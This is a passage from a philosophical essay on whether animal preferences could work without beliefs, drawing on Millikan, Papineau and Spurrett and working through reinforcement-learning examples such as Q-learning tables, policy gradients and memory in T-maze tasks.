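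These are games between individuals, but Millikan's theory also covers states that one mechanism inside an animal produces and another uses. Adrenaline works roughly like one of Zollman's reports. It reaches the heart and the gut at the same time, speeding up one and slowing down the other. Neither organ has to rank actions or represent a goal. Millikan could reply that adrenaline still directs each organ to do something, which makes it a pushmi-pullyu signal with several directive functions. The report would be more fully separate from these instructions only if what a receiver does depended on something besides the signal.

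Chen's own game has this feature. The state of the world has three parts. The sender observes two of them and sends a two-part signal, while the receiver observes the signal and the remaining part. Chen describes the game abstractly, but it fits an animal with water on one side and food on the other. Its visual system, the sender, detects which side each is on and whether there is a predator by the food. The system that moves its legs, the receiver, has access to whether the animal is thirsty or hungry. The animal should go to the food if it is hungry and there is no predator, and otherwise to the water.

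In the tidiest solutions, one part of the signal indicates where the water and food are, and the other whether there is a predator. With a predator present, the signal determines what the animal should do, so it works as an instruction. With no predator, the animal can go either way on the same information about where things are, so the signal works as a report. When Chen's simulated learners found a stable solution with the best possible payoff, it was a tidy one only about a third of the time. In the others, some parts of the signal had no constant meaning, though the learners did equally well, so perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee that an animal has separate reports inside it. Chen allows that one could also read every signal in the game as a report. The game also starts with a receiver that can take the third part of the state into account, so it doesn't explain where that ability came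 from.

### Papineau's definition of belief-like states

In this example, the visual signal isn't tied to any one action because the animal's needs change, and Papineau defines belief-like states in much the same way. He defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce some definite effect, such as food or warmth. A belief-like state has no effects of its own. It serves whichever motivational state is active by indicating what would work in the present circumstances. For example, an animal that recognises a fruit tree will shelter under it when too hot and climb it when hungry.

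This avoids the question of whether Sterelny's monkey has one representation of an eagle or a separate detector for each distance. However finely an animal discriminates between trees, it can respond differently to the same tree at the same distance when it is hot and when it is hungry.

If Papineau is right, belief-like states can't have existed before motivational states, because they would have had nothing to serve. An animal would need at least two motivational states, since a state that served only hunger would be tied to feeding. But this follows from his definition, not from evidence about the past. It also doesn't imply that preferences came first, because motivational states need not rank actions. The cleaning robot with a fixed routine has no preferences, but it uses its map both to sweep and to recharge, so the map could be belief-like in Papineau's sense. The definition doesn't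 require an animal to store anything either, so the thirsty fly's registering of moist air could count as belief-like, although it isn't a proto-belief.

A definition based on how an animal uses a state also has an advantage over one based on the state's content. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, the core claims of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations are. In that case, we couldn't distinguish the hen's call from a belief by whether it has both descriptive and directive content, but we could still do so by whether it serves several motives.

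It can be hard to tell whether one state serves several motives. An animal might seek shade when it sees a shadow and climb when it sees fruit, without using a single representation of the tree for both. Frogs seem to work like this. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without disrupting the others.

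Papineau distinguishes two kinds of learning and concludes that only one, response-outcome learning, implies belief-like states in his sense. In stimulus-response learning, an animal connects a stimulus with a response but doesn't register what the response is good for. In response-outcome learning, it also registers what the response brings. Suppose a hungry rat gets food for pressing a lever when a bell rings. If it has learned only to connect the bell with pressing, it will press at the bell whether or not it is hungry. If it has also learned that pressing brings food, it will press only when it wants food. It could also learn to pull a chain for water at the same bell, and it would then press when hungry and pull when thirsty.

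That conclusion needs some care, because hunger can itself be part of a stimulus. A rat that had learned to press whenever it heard the bell and felt hungry would pass this test without registering that pressing brings food. Experiments that make one food worthless to the rat are more informative.

Even a rat that registers outcomes may not have fully separated its information from its behaviour. Dickinson found that rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often when they don't press. But if a brief flash comes before each delivery that arrives without a press, they learn to press, as though they attributed that food to the flash. Papineau thinks that what they know about the lever is a disposition to press it when hungry. If so, they can use this knowledge only for pressing. He suspects that most animals store most of what they know about causes this way, but register present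 objects, such as trees, in perceptual states that can serve several motives. Some reports might therefore have separated from instructions long before others did.

### Whether the two halves had to separate together

Millikan's argument suggests pure reports and pure instructions would have to appear at about the same time, since each is useless without the other. But pure reports could be useful without pure instructions if something else could use them, and a fixed set of drives might be enough. In *Efficient Cognition* (2018), Schulz treats representing the world and representing what to do as separate evolutionary questions.

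His argument from efficiency also implies that the two halves would evolve for different reasons. An animal with few needs might have to piece together evidence from many cues, as the reed-warbler does with eggs. It would benefit from a single state that summarised the evidence, even if its responses were fixed. An animal with simple, reliable cues but many needs to trade off would benefit from a rule for working out what to do, even if it stored nothing about the world. So the halves could have separated at different times, and in a different order in different lineages. Efficiency alone doesn't determine which separated first in any given lineage.

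### When several states need the same legs

Spurrett accepts that a pushmi-pullyu state has elements of both a proto-belief and a simple motivation, but replies that an animal with several such states will often face conflicts between them. One may prompt it to walk towards something while another prompts it to sit down and scratch an itch, and both actions need the same legs. Something has to resolve the conflict at a final common path. He concedes that this "needn't inevitably involve preferences", but thinks it will be more efficient if it does.

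This isn't a very strong objection to Millikan. She claims that the earliest representations combined a report and an instruction, and an animal could have had such states for a long time before they conflicted much. When they did conflict, a fixed order of priority could have been enough. A chick that hears its mother's food call and an alarm call together should probably always obey the alarm. The sea slug's hormone also settles a conflict without preferences, but Spurrett notes in *Affording Affordances* that a slug laying its eggs beside food can't eat the food either.

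The reply works better as an account of what happened next. Suppose the chick hears the food call while it is warming itself in a patch of sun. A fixed order of priority would often lead to the wrong choice, because the better choice depends on how hungry and how cold the chick is. If the strengths of its two responses varied with these needs, the chick could come to have preferences in the same way as an animal with competing circuits for movement. Its representations would still all be pushmi-pullyu states, but of varying strength. Spurrett describes a similar idea from the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, who proposes that the brain starts preparing several possible actions at once, and that these compete while the brain is still working out their details.

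Spurrett also suggests that as preferences became more elaborate, they could have caused belief to separate from desire. He doesn't give a mechanism, but it's easy to imagine one. In a fixed hierarchy, the food call either makes the chick run or is blocked. Once the call merely raises the value of running, it can also affect the value of other actions, such as pecking at a nearby beetle or staying close to a rival chick. The more actions the call affects, the less it is tied to any one of them, and the closer it comes to being a report that there is food. On this account, the first preferences would have evolved after the first pushmi-pullyu states but before the first beliefs.

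Drives that merely took turns could also lead to this separation, without preferences, because one state could still serve several motives. For example, an animal could use the same state to find a tree for shade at noon and for fruit in the evening.

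## How an agent can learn what to do without a model of the world

Spurrett's main argument that preferences can work without beliefs comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) uses the term for any setting in which an agent learns from reward signals instead of explicit demonstrations. Some reinforcement-learning programs are model-free, meaning they learn which actions are rewarded without learning what those actions lead to. If such a program ends up with a useful ranking of its actions, it is what Spurrett calls "a kind of existence proof", a working example of preferences without a world model.

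### A table of action values

For example, an animal in a small maze might start each trip at a junction, where it can go left to a room with food or right to a room with water. Eating the food is worth 10 to it, and drinking the water is worth 4. The trip ends when it eats or drinks.

A state is a situation the agent can tell apart from others, in this case the junction or one of the rooms. An action is something it can do in a state, and a reward is a number it receives after acting. Going left has a reward of 0, because there is nothing to eat on the way, while eating has a reward of 10. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* defines the value of an action as the sum of the future rewards the agent can expect after taking it.

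One model-free method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of state and action. The maze needs only four entries: left and right at the junction, eating in one room and drinking in the other. They can all start at 0. After each action, the agent changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the entry for action a in state s, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old entry. The agent has just received reward r and reached state s′. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ the agent can take in s′, or 0 if the trip is over. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths of an immediate one.

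The part in square brackets is the prediction error. It compares the old estimate with a newer one, made up of the reward received and the discounted value of the state reached. (Some dopamine cells in mammals seem to signal an error of this kind.) The learning rate α determines how much of the error the agent corrects at once. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps going left learns as follows:

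| Trip | Value of going left after the trip | Value of eating after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| After many trips | 9 | 10 |

The first meal does not change the value of going left, because eating still had a value of 0 when the agent entered the room. By the second trip, eating has a value of 5, so the value of going left rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes how value can pass back in this way along a chain of any length. The state just before the reward becomes rewarding, then the one before that, until the first correct choice has gained value. This algorithm implements the secondary reinforcement that Papineau mentions.

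If the agent also tries the other side often enough, the values settle at 9 for going left and 3.6 for going right. The agent now ranks left above right, but it hasn't stored the fact that food is on the left. The value of going left would also be 9 if the reward were shade or a mate worth 10, or a 50% chance of something worth 20.

Robson's bandit is simpler because each choice produces its reward immediately. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) point out in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that expected reward and value are the same in bandit problems, which can make learning look easier than it is. In the maze, an agent that considered only immediate rewards would never learn to prefer left, since both turns have an immediate reward of 0.

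### When the values come out right

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges with probability 1 to the correct values for the best policy, under conditions that include the agent continuing to try every action in every state and the table having a separate entry for each pair of state and action. Once the values are correct, an agent that takes the highest-valued action in each state follows the best policy.

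The proof also requires that the rewards have an upper limit, and that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that don't change. Computer scientists call such a problem a Markov decision process. Finally, the learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. Their sum grows without limit, so the agent can correct an initial error of any size. Their squares add up to only about 0.64, so the effects of luck die away. A constant rate of 0.5 fails this condition, and works in the maze only because the rewards there never vary.

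An agent that always took the action with the highest value would not meet the requirement to try everything. If it went right on its first two trips, going right would have a value of 0.9 and going left would still have a value of 0, so it would never find the food. Programs usually avoid this by sometimes choosing at random. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that the requirement to try everything may seem strong, but say that no method could guarantee the best policy with a weaker one when outcomes depend on chance.

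No animal could meet this requirement, because it would have to keep approaching predators. The theorem concerns what the rule achieves in the long run, but an animal has to do well enough after a few attempts. This is a reason to expect animals to be born with some values. The theorem holds for any starting values, so inborn ones would not prevent an animal from learning better ones.

### When the food loses its value

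Suppose the agent has learned the values 9 and 3.6, and then, while it is outside the maze, the food becomes worthless to it, perhaps because it eats the same food there and falls ill. It would now do better to go right, but its table hasn't changed, so it still goes left.

| Trip | Value of going left after the trip | Value of eating after the trip | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 9 | 10 | Left |
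| 1 | 9 | 5 | Left |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 | Left |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 | Left |
| 4 | 2.81 | 0.63 | Right |

On the first trip, the agent updates the value of going left when it enters the room, before it discovers that the food is worthless. The drop in value then passes back to earlier choices as slowly as the rise did. The agent makes four useless trips before the value of going left falls below 3.6.

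The agent needs only four trips because it corrects half of each error. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, it would need 202. Low learning rates make values more accurate when rewards are noisy and the world is stable, but they also make the agent slow to adjust when the world changes.

In the maze, an agent with a world model would store that left leads to food and right to water, along with the worth of each. If it recognised the food that made it ill as the food in the maze, it could change that food's worth from 10 to 0, calculate that going left is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, and go right on its next trip. Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, on animals.

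This flexibility requires more computation. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a model-free agent can efficiently look up a stored value but can't change its policy until it experiences the consequences directly, while an agent with a model can adapt quickly but has to do extensive calculations. Ten junctions in a row with two options each make 1,024 possible routes. An agent with a model may have to search through many of them, though there are shortcuts, whereas a model-free agent compares two numbers at each junction.

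A model can also take up much more memory. With 100 states and four actions in each, a value table has 400 entries. A full table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state under each action has 40,000. A model needs far fewer entries if each action in a given state always has the same result.

Some schemes are in between. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in each state after a given state or action, with later visits discounted. It stores the reward for each state separately. In the maze, going left has an entry of 0.9 for the food room and 0 for the water room, and going right has the reverse. The agent multiplies each entry by the reward in that room:

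Left: (0.9 × 10) + (0 × 4) = 9

Right: (0 × 10) + (0.9 × 4) = 3.6

If the food room's reward changes from 10 to 0, the value of going left immediately falls to 0, without the agent searching through any routes. The agent is slower to adapt when the routes themselves change. Suppose someone puts the agent in the corridor between the junction and the food room, and it finds that the corridor now leads to an empty room. An agent with a world model could infer that going left at the junction no longer leads to food. With the basic successor representation, the entries for the junction would still include the food room until the agent had made more trips from the junction.

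The successor representation falls between having a world model and lacking one. It stores an expectation of where an action leads, which an animal can use whether it is hungry or thirsty, and this comes close to being a proto-belief. Q-learning is a safer example for Spurrett, because each entry combines where an action leads with how much that is worth, and the agent cannot separate the two.

### What the existence proof establishes

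Q-learning is good evidence that preferences can function without a world model. The entries in its table rank actions by expected payoff in each state the agent can detect, and this ranking determines what the agent does.

Slow adjustment is also less of a problem than in the maze example if the state includes the agent's own condition. If the table has separate entries for being hungry and being full at the junction, then after enough trips in both conditions, the agent can go left when hungry and right when full without delay. The problem remains for changes that the table has no entries for, such as a familiar food becoming poisonous. Adding conditions also makes the table larger. Five levels of hunger and five of thirst would increase the maze's four entries to 100, and the agent would have to learn each from experience.

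The more serious limitation is that the rewards of 10 and 4 put food and water on a single scale before the program learns anything. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, notes that reinforcement learning agents have a reward function, specified in advance, that gives a weight to each of their basic aims, such as nourishment and safety. Q-learning extends this common currency from eating and drinking to the actions that lead to them, but it doesn't explain where the currency comes from. A programmer can choose the numbers, but in an animal, natural selection would have to produce a reward signal that made food and water comparable, which is much of what Spurrett's efficiency argument is meant to explain.

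Spurrett warns that these programs usually have no bodies, and that they often receive inputs already sorted into states, which might introduce something belief-like. The proof also applies best to agents with a few fixed aims. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, its policy must encode a model of its environment, though agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need one.

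Some living animals may be close to the design Spurrett has in mind. He mentions that sea slugs can do some reinforcement learning, but that researchers haven't found behaviour in them that seems to depend on stored representations of things that are no longer present. A program can't establish that such a design is biologically realistic, but a slug that learns from reward would at least make it more believable. However, learning from reward is evidence of preferences only if it involves values, and it may not.

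### Learning without storing values

Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, review policy-gradient models, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without first learning the values of its actions. They argue that these models explain some findings about behaviour and the brain more simply than value-based models do. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* reports that a model of this kind fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched value-learning model.

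In the simplest version, each action has a number, H, for the strength of the agent's tendency to perform it. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* gives a general formula for turning these numbers into probabilities. At the junction, it becomes

P(left) = e^H(left) / (e^H(left) + e^H(right))

If both tendencies start at 0, the agent is equally likely to go either way. After each trip, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed its choice. It then strengthens the tendency it acted on by

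α × (total reward) × (1 − probability of that choice)

and weakens the other by the same amount. Suppose that α is 0.1. If the agent's first trip is to the left, the total is 9, so H(left) rises to 0.1 × 9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and H(right) falls to −0.45. The agent will now go left with a probability of about 71%. If its first trip had been to the right, the total would have been 3.6, and the probability of going right would have risen to only 59%. Both choices strengthen themselves, but going left does so more, so on average the agent comes to favour it.

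The gap between the tendencies generally keeps growing as long as going left is better at all, so they don't settle at 9 and 3.6, or at any other measure of payoff. If the food were worth only 5, the agent would still learn to go left nearly every time, though usually more slowly. *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) points out that adding 1,000 to every tendency wouldn't change the agent's choices.

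Computer scientists call these numbers "preferences", but not in Spurrett's sense, which requires a preference to have an interpretation in terms of reward. The field's standard textbook explains, in a passage that *2.7 Gradient Bandits* repeats, that such a number "has no interpretation in terms of reward".

Fox and Loewenstein reply that these methods are value-free only when the agent acts. To learn, the agent needs to know how successful an action was, which requires an estimate of the action's value. In the maze, this estimate is the 9 or 3.6 it calculates at the end of a trip. They call such values "volatile" because the agent uses them once and doesn't keep them.

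They also question whether doing without stored values is simpler. A policy-gradient model may have fewer numbers for a scientist to fit to the data, but an agent that learned this way would have to remember its whole trip until the end, so that when it ate, it still had a record of having turned left. A Q-learning agent can update its table after every step and forget how it got there. Some policy-gradient methods use fading traces of recent actions instead of a full record, but these also take memory. Stored values might therefore be easier for a very simple animal.

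Sripada similarly distinguishes a common currency used in learning from one used in deciding. A policy-gradient agent uses a common currency only for learning, which lets it decide faster. Sripada also argues that the policy conveys information about value, since it selects the actions that maximise expected value. But the agent itself doesn't seem to contain that information. Someone who knew how the agent had learned could infer that its actions were good, but they could infer the same about a well-adapted reflex.

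The distinction between learning and deciding creates a difficulty for part of Spurrett's argument. He says that an agent can have preferences without learning, but can't learn by reinforcement without preferences, because reinforcement is evaluative. A policy-gradient agent does evaluate what it has done, and to do so it needs a scale for comparing food and water, which is already something desire-like. But the agent evaluates a trip that is over, whereas a preference ranks the actions available now.

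### Preference or habit

Spurrett also argues that a policy is itself a set of preferences, because it ranks the actions in each state, with ties allowed. This is true of a policy that comes with a table of values, but a policy can also be just a list of what to do in each state. An entry such as "At the junction, go left" doesn't rank anything, and Spurrett elsewhere treats lookup tables as a way of settling conflicts without preferences.

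Graded tendencies are harder to classify because they do rank actions, and payoffs have shaped that ranking. One case that would show how they differ from values is a drop in the maze's food from 10 to 5, which would still leave the food as the better choice.

| What guides the agent | What its strength reflects | What happens to its strength on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | Expected payoff | Falls from 9 to 4.5 |
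| Policy-gradient tendency | Which action has paid better | Keeps rising, more slowly |
| Habit formed by repetition | How often the agent has gone left | Keeps rising as before |

All three agents would keep going left, so we couldn't tell them apart by their choices at the junction. The difference would become apparent if an action were paired with new alternatives. Suppose that an animal has learned at one junction to choose A, worth 5, over B, worth 1, and at another to choose C, worth 9, over D, worth 8. It then has to choose between A and C. If it has stored how much each is worth, it can compare 5 with 9 and choose C, but if it has only tendencies, it may well choose A. This is because the tendency towards an action grows faster, on average, the more that action is worth relative to the alternatives, and A was better than B by 4, while C was better than D by only 1.

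This matters for the efficiency argument because tendencies learned against particular rivals lose much of the advantage that values have over pairwise rules in Robson's example of 20 foods. Sripada discusses a similar problem within a single brain. One system might value option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a policy-gradient system recommends B, and there is no obvious way to weigh those values against a recommendation. Sripada proposes that the brain values the systems themselves, by their accuracy, speed and effort, and follows the better one. Human brains may do this, but it would be hard for a creature without beliefs.

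A graded tendency therefore differs from a habit formed by repetition, because rewards determine which action it favours. But it isn't a preference in Spurrett's sense, because it doesn't represent the action's value. One could define preferences more loosely to include graded tendencies, but then the argument that preferences are efficient would no longer apply to all of them.

Many researchers use "habit" for anything model-free, which adds to the confusion. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* explains that in both habits and model-free control, people respond according to past rewards instead of current goals. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning is driven entirely by the value of outcomes, whereas habits don't depend on outcomes. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* likewise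 reports modelling evidence that people learn habits through repetition alone.

A habit of this kind can be very hard to tell apart from learned values. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people. In six of them, people learned by trial and error which of three responses was correct for each of several stimuli. If a process that learns from reward was guiding them, each mistake should have made them less likely to repeat it. They did avoid past mistakes when there were few enough stimuli for working memory to track. But with six stimuli, people in four of the five relevant datasets seemed not to learn from their mistakes in this way.

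The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whatever response a person gave to a stimulus, right or wrong. In simulations, the slow process alone performed no better than chance. But when working memory steered choices towards rewarded responses, the slow process repeated those responses more often, and its tendencies came to resemble those of an agent that had learned from reward.

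These experiments involved people, who have plenty of stored information to guide their habits, so they don't show how a simpler animal learns. They do show that behaviour can follow payoffs closely without any single state that represents them. If Collins is right, what looked like model-free values in these tasks depended partly on memory, which is nearly the opposite of what Spurrett's argument requires. Q-learning still proves that an agent can learn what to do without a model of the world. But an animal that learns from reward and apparently has no such model doesn't necessarily have preferences.

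### Values that selection sets

An agent can also have a good policy without learning anything, because selection can set a whole policy just as it sets the threshold at which an animal flees. Animals whose inborn policies bring in more food and water leave more offspring, so better policies tend to spread without any animal calculating a prediction error.

Selection is usually much slower than learning. If one animal in a thousand is born with a tendency to go left in the maze, and these animals leave 10% more offspring than the others, they would take about 73 generations to become half the population. A learner might discover the food in a few trips. Selection also depends on an animal's success over its whole life, so a useless tendency can spread along with a useful one. But selection can make animals avoid dangers that no individual could survive often enough to learn about.

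But a good inborn policy doesn't have to include preferences. In the maze, an animal with inborn values of 9 and 3.6 would behave the same as one with values of 100 and 1, or one with a reflex to turn left. Selection couldn't favor any of them for its choices, and the reflex would probably use the least energy.

Inborn values are more useful to an animal with several needs. In a fly, for example, the circuit for moving towards moisture might have a strength of 2 × thirst × moisture, and the circuit for feeding a strength of 1 × hunger × smell of food. If thirst is 3, moisture is 2, hunger is 4 and smell is 2, the strengths are 12 and 8, so the fly heads for the water. If hunger rises to 8, the strength of the feeding circuit rises to 16, and the fly feeds instead. The fly's choices depend on the ratio of the two inborn weights, 2 to 1, which small mutations could gradually adjust.

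If these strengths track payoffs well enough, they count as preferences, even though the fly neither learns nor stores anything about its surroundings. This mechanism is in one respect a better model for Spurrett's scenario than Q-learning, because it requires no prediction error, random exploration or reward signal. But it works only for cues and needs that were important to the fly's ancestors, and it cannot correct a weight that has become wrong.

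Learning could have developed from this starting point if a mutation let reward adjust connections that selection had already built. Preferences would then be older than reinforcement learning. But reward could just as well have first strengthened tendencies that involved no values, in which case some animals learned from reward before they had preferences.

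## Whether discriminations and value estimates are already beliefs

A Q-learning agent has to register that it is at the junction before it can look up a value, and a thirsty fly has to register moist air before it can move towards it. A critic could say that these states are already beliefs, so neither the agent nor the fly acts on preferences alone. The critic could add that the values are beliefs too, because a value of 9 for going left is correct only if going left yields that much reward.

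### Registering a predator

Spurrett considers the first of these objections himself. If an animal ranks hiding above feeding when a predator is near, something in it must register that a predator is near. This is a possible fact about the world, so perhaps the state that registers it is a perceptual proto-belief. The state that registers the animal's own thirst might be one too.

He replies that such states don't meet any reasonable standard for a proto-belief. They don't have to support inferences or combine with one another as the parts of a thought do. They may also vanish as soon as their causes do, but he requires at minimum that a proto-belief can play a part in an animal's cognition when its trigger is absent. He thinks calling purely momentary states proto-beliefs would "intolerably trivialise" the notion.

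Sterelny also denied that detection systems involve anything belief-like, even though they must generalise a little (no two gusts of air are quite the same). He wasn't trying to show that preferences came first, which is some reason to doubt that the threshold was chosen just to secure that conclusion. With a much lower threshold, the cockroach would have beliefs, and perhaps so would the sensor in an air bag. Every animal that responds to anything would then have beliefs, and it would be trivially true that beliefs came first.

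However, the two thresholds differ, because Sterelny's decoupling depends on how many behaviours a state can influence, not on whether the animal stores it. In an animal with preferences, registering a predator can affect the value of many actions at once. By Sterelny's or Papineau's standard, this makes the animal's discriminations more belief-like than the cockroach's, and they fall short of being proto-beliefs mainly because they aren't stored.

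Storage doesn't seem essential to belief in the ordinary sense. Someone with severe amnesia who is looking at a cup presumably believes there is a cup on the table, even if they will forget it when they look away. While the belief lasts, they can use it to work out that they should move the cup before spreading a tablecloth. The fly probably can't do anything like this with moist air, but that is because it can't draw inferences, not because it can't store anything.

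The threshold for belief is therefore partly a choice about how to use the word. If we call the fly's response to moisture a belief, we can still ask whether preferences could work before animals had stored beliefs, and the answer will be the same. But storage isn't an arbitrary threshold, because some tasks require it.

### A cue that disappears

Learning programs often avoid such tasks because programmers give them a complete description of their situation. Spurrett mentions that a program learning chess usually receives the positions of all the pieces, so it doesn't have to tell bishops from pawns by looking at them.

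A complete description can save the program from interpreting an image. Interpretation may be difficult, but it doesn't require memory if everything relevant is in the image. The description can also include facts that an animal in the same position couldn't detect, such as what is behind a rock or what was visible a minute ago.

Computer scientists use a task called the T-maze to study the second problem. The agent starts in a corridor that ends at a junction, where one turn leads to a reward. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) describes a version with only four possible observations. The agent sees "up" or "down" at the start, depending on where the reward is, then "corridor", and finally "junction". The junction looks the same whichever turn is correct.

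*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) gives the correct turn a reward of 4 and the wrong one a reward of −0.1, and makes the two cues equally likely. An agent that relies only on what it now observes can have only one value for each turn, and both values come to

(0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × −0.1) = 1.95

An agent that forgets the cue is right half the time, whether it always turns the same way or chooses at random. Practice can't help, because its estimate of 1.95 is already the correct average. An agent that remembers the cue can earn 4 every time. Watkins and Dayan's proof doesn't apply to the forgetful agent, because the result of a turn depends on something missing from its present observation.

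In *More Than Irrational* (2025), simulated agents could visit a side room to see an object, and then had to go to the place with the same object. An agent with a perfect memory looked once and went straight to the right place. One with a 40% chance of losing its memory observed the object more times, and one with a 70% chance learned to go back and check. The agent with no memory didn't visit the room at all, since it couldn't have used the information by the time it had to choose.

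The memory needed is small. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the least memory an agent needs to reproduce an expert's behaviour in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*. If one of two equally likely cues shows the agent which way to turn at the end of a corridor, it must store one bit from when the cue disappears until it turns, however long the corridor is. In another example, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, then has to wait. With two equally likely options for each, it needs two bits while it waits, one after grasping the object, and none after putting it down. It doesn't need to store the slot if it will be shown the slot again before it has to use it.

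An agent can also do without information that doesn't affect its actions. In one task Li and colleagues studied, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the mass never changed what the expert did. With 512 masses, agents that learned the task stored about 0.03 bits while grasping the object, whereas agents that also had to identify the mass stored up to 8.71 bits. An agent can therefore overcome the limits of its present input without a detailed model of the world.

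A single bit can still be a stored representation. The memory of the cue passes Spurrett's minimal test because the agent uses it when the cue is absent. But if the memory only determines one turn, it has a single use, like the reed-warbler's trace of a cuckoo. It could equally well be an instruction to turn upward or a record that the reward is up there.

These possibilities can lead to different behavior if the agent has more than one need. Suppose one arm of the maze has food, the other has water, and the cue indicates which is which. An agent whose needs don't change in the corridor can decide at the start and store only the turn. But if it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, or hungry on the way to the water, the stored turn will take it to the wrong arm. The table shows how often agents with different memories would reach what they need.

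| What the agent stores | If its need never changes | If its need changes on 20% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Which way to turn | 100% | 80% |
| Which side the food is on | 100% | 100% |

The last two agents each store one bit, but only the last one can use its bit for both needs. Its memory is a proto-belief, and its preferences determine how it uses that memory. Belief-free preferences are therefore not enough when the best action depends on something the agent can't detect at the time. This holds however we define belief, since no ranking based only on the observation "junction" can do better than 50%.

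An animal might get around the limit without storing anything internally. Li and colleagues had to check for policies that encoded information in the robot's pose. Similarly, an animal that followed the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other could choose its turn by which side the wall was on. At each moment, it would need only its present sense of touch. This works only if the corridor has walls to follow and nothing pushes the animal away from them.

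Memories that look like bodily states are a harder problem for Spurrett. In his account, preferences depend on what the agent now detects about the world and itself. If an internal record of a cue counted as something the agent detects about itself, every memory would count as present input, and preferences "without stored representations" could use any stored representation. "Itself" therefore has to mean something narrower, such as the agent's bodily condition.

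But a bodily condition can also carry information about the world. Suppose that the sight of a predator releases a hormone that takes ten minutes to break down, and that until then, the animal values hiding more and feeding and calling less. The hormone outlasts the sighting and affects several kinds of behaviour. We could describe this condition as a state of alarm or as a very crude proto-belief that a predator is nearby. If it counts as a proto-belief, a simple animal might need only a chemical that breaks down slowly to have one, and the period when animals had preferences without proto-beliefs could have been short.

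More demanding memories are harder to acquire. Li and colleagues' agents became less reliable as the delay grew, and none of 32 attempts succeeded when the agents had to hold two or three bits for 100 steps. Animals may also have to replace old information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a chain of T-mazes with a new cue at the start of each corridor. If the cues were random, an agent that never replaced the first cue would do no better than chance at later junctions.

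Learning values can itself produce the necessary memories. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used tasks based on experiments in which mice smelled an odour and then usually received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, no drink came on 10% of trials. The longer a mouse has waited without a drink, the more likely it is that none is coming, so the value of its situation depends on how long it has waited as well as on what it smells now.

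Hennig and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to estimate only this value, a single number. The networks' activity could carry information from one moment to the next. The researchers compared this activity with an ideal observer's "belief", meaning the probability of each of 25 hidden states given everything the observer has seen so far. A linear readout of the activity accounted for about 67% of the variation in these probabilities after training, compared with 41% before. Smaller networks could estimate value even though their activity resembled beliefs less closely.

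This gives some support to Spurrett's suggestion that belief-like states first arose to serve preferences. It also complicates his existence proof, because an agent whose training rewarded only good estimates of value may still contain a good deal of information about hidden parts of its world. To show that such an agent works without proto-beliefs, we would have to look inside it or test what else it can do with that information.

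### Values that can be wrong

The reply about momentary states doesn't cover learned values, because an agent stores them. After the food in the earlier maze became worthless, the Q-learning agent still valued going left at 9. This looks like a mistake about the world, and beliefs are the usual example of states that can be mistaken in that way. Spurrett himself says preferences have to represent the returns on actions "accurately enough" for an animal to choose better than it otherwise would.

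An argument by the philosopher Nicholas Shea strengthens the objection. Some dopamine cells in monkeys seem to signal prediction errors, since they fire more than usual when juice arrives unexpectedly and less when expected juice doesn't arrive. Shea argues that this signal is metarepresentational, meaning that it represents something about the content of another representation.

Spurrett discusses the argument of Shea's paper *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) in a blog post of the same title. He compares two remarks about a price tag. The remark that it came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag, but the remark that the price is lower than last week is about the tag's content, so only the second is metarepresentational. Likewise, if an agent expects a meal worth 10 and gets one worth 0, an error signal of −10 indicates that the estimate was 10 too high.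 The signal also has the function of lowering the estimate, so Shea considers it a pushmi-pullyu representation.

If Shea is right, the estimate must have content of its own, or it couldn't be too high. This requires little content. Pain and Mann (2024) explain in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* that the model-free system Shea discusses has only a single estimate of the expected reward for each behaviour.

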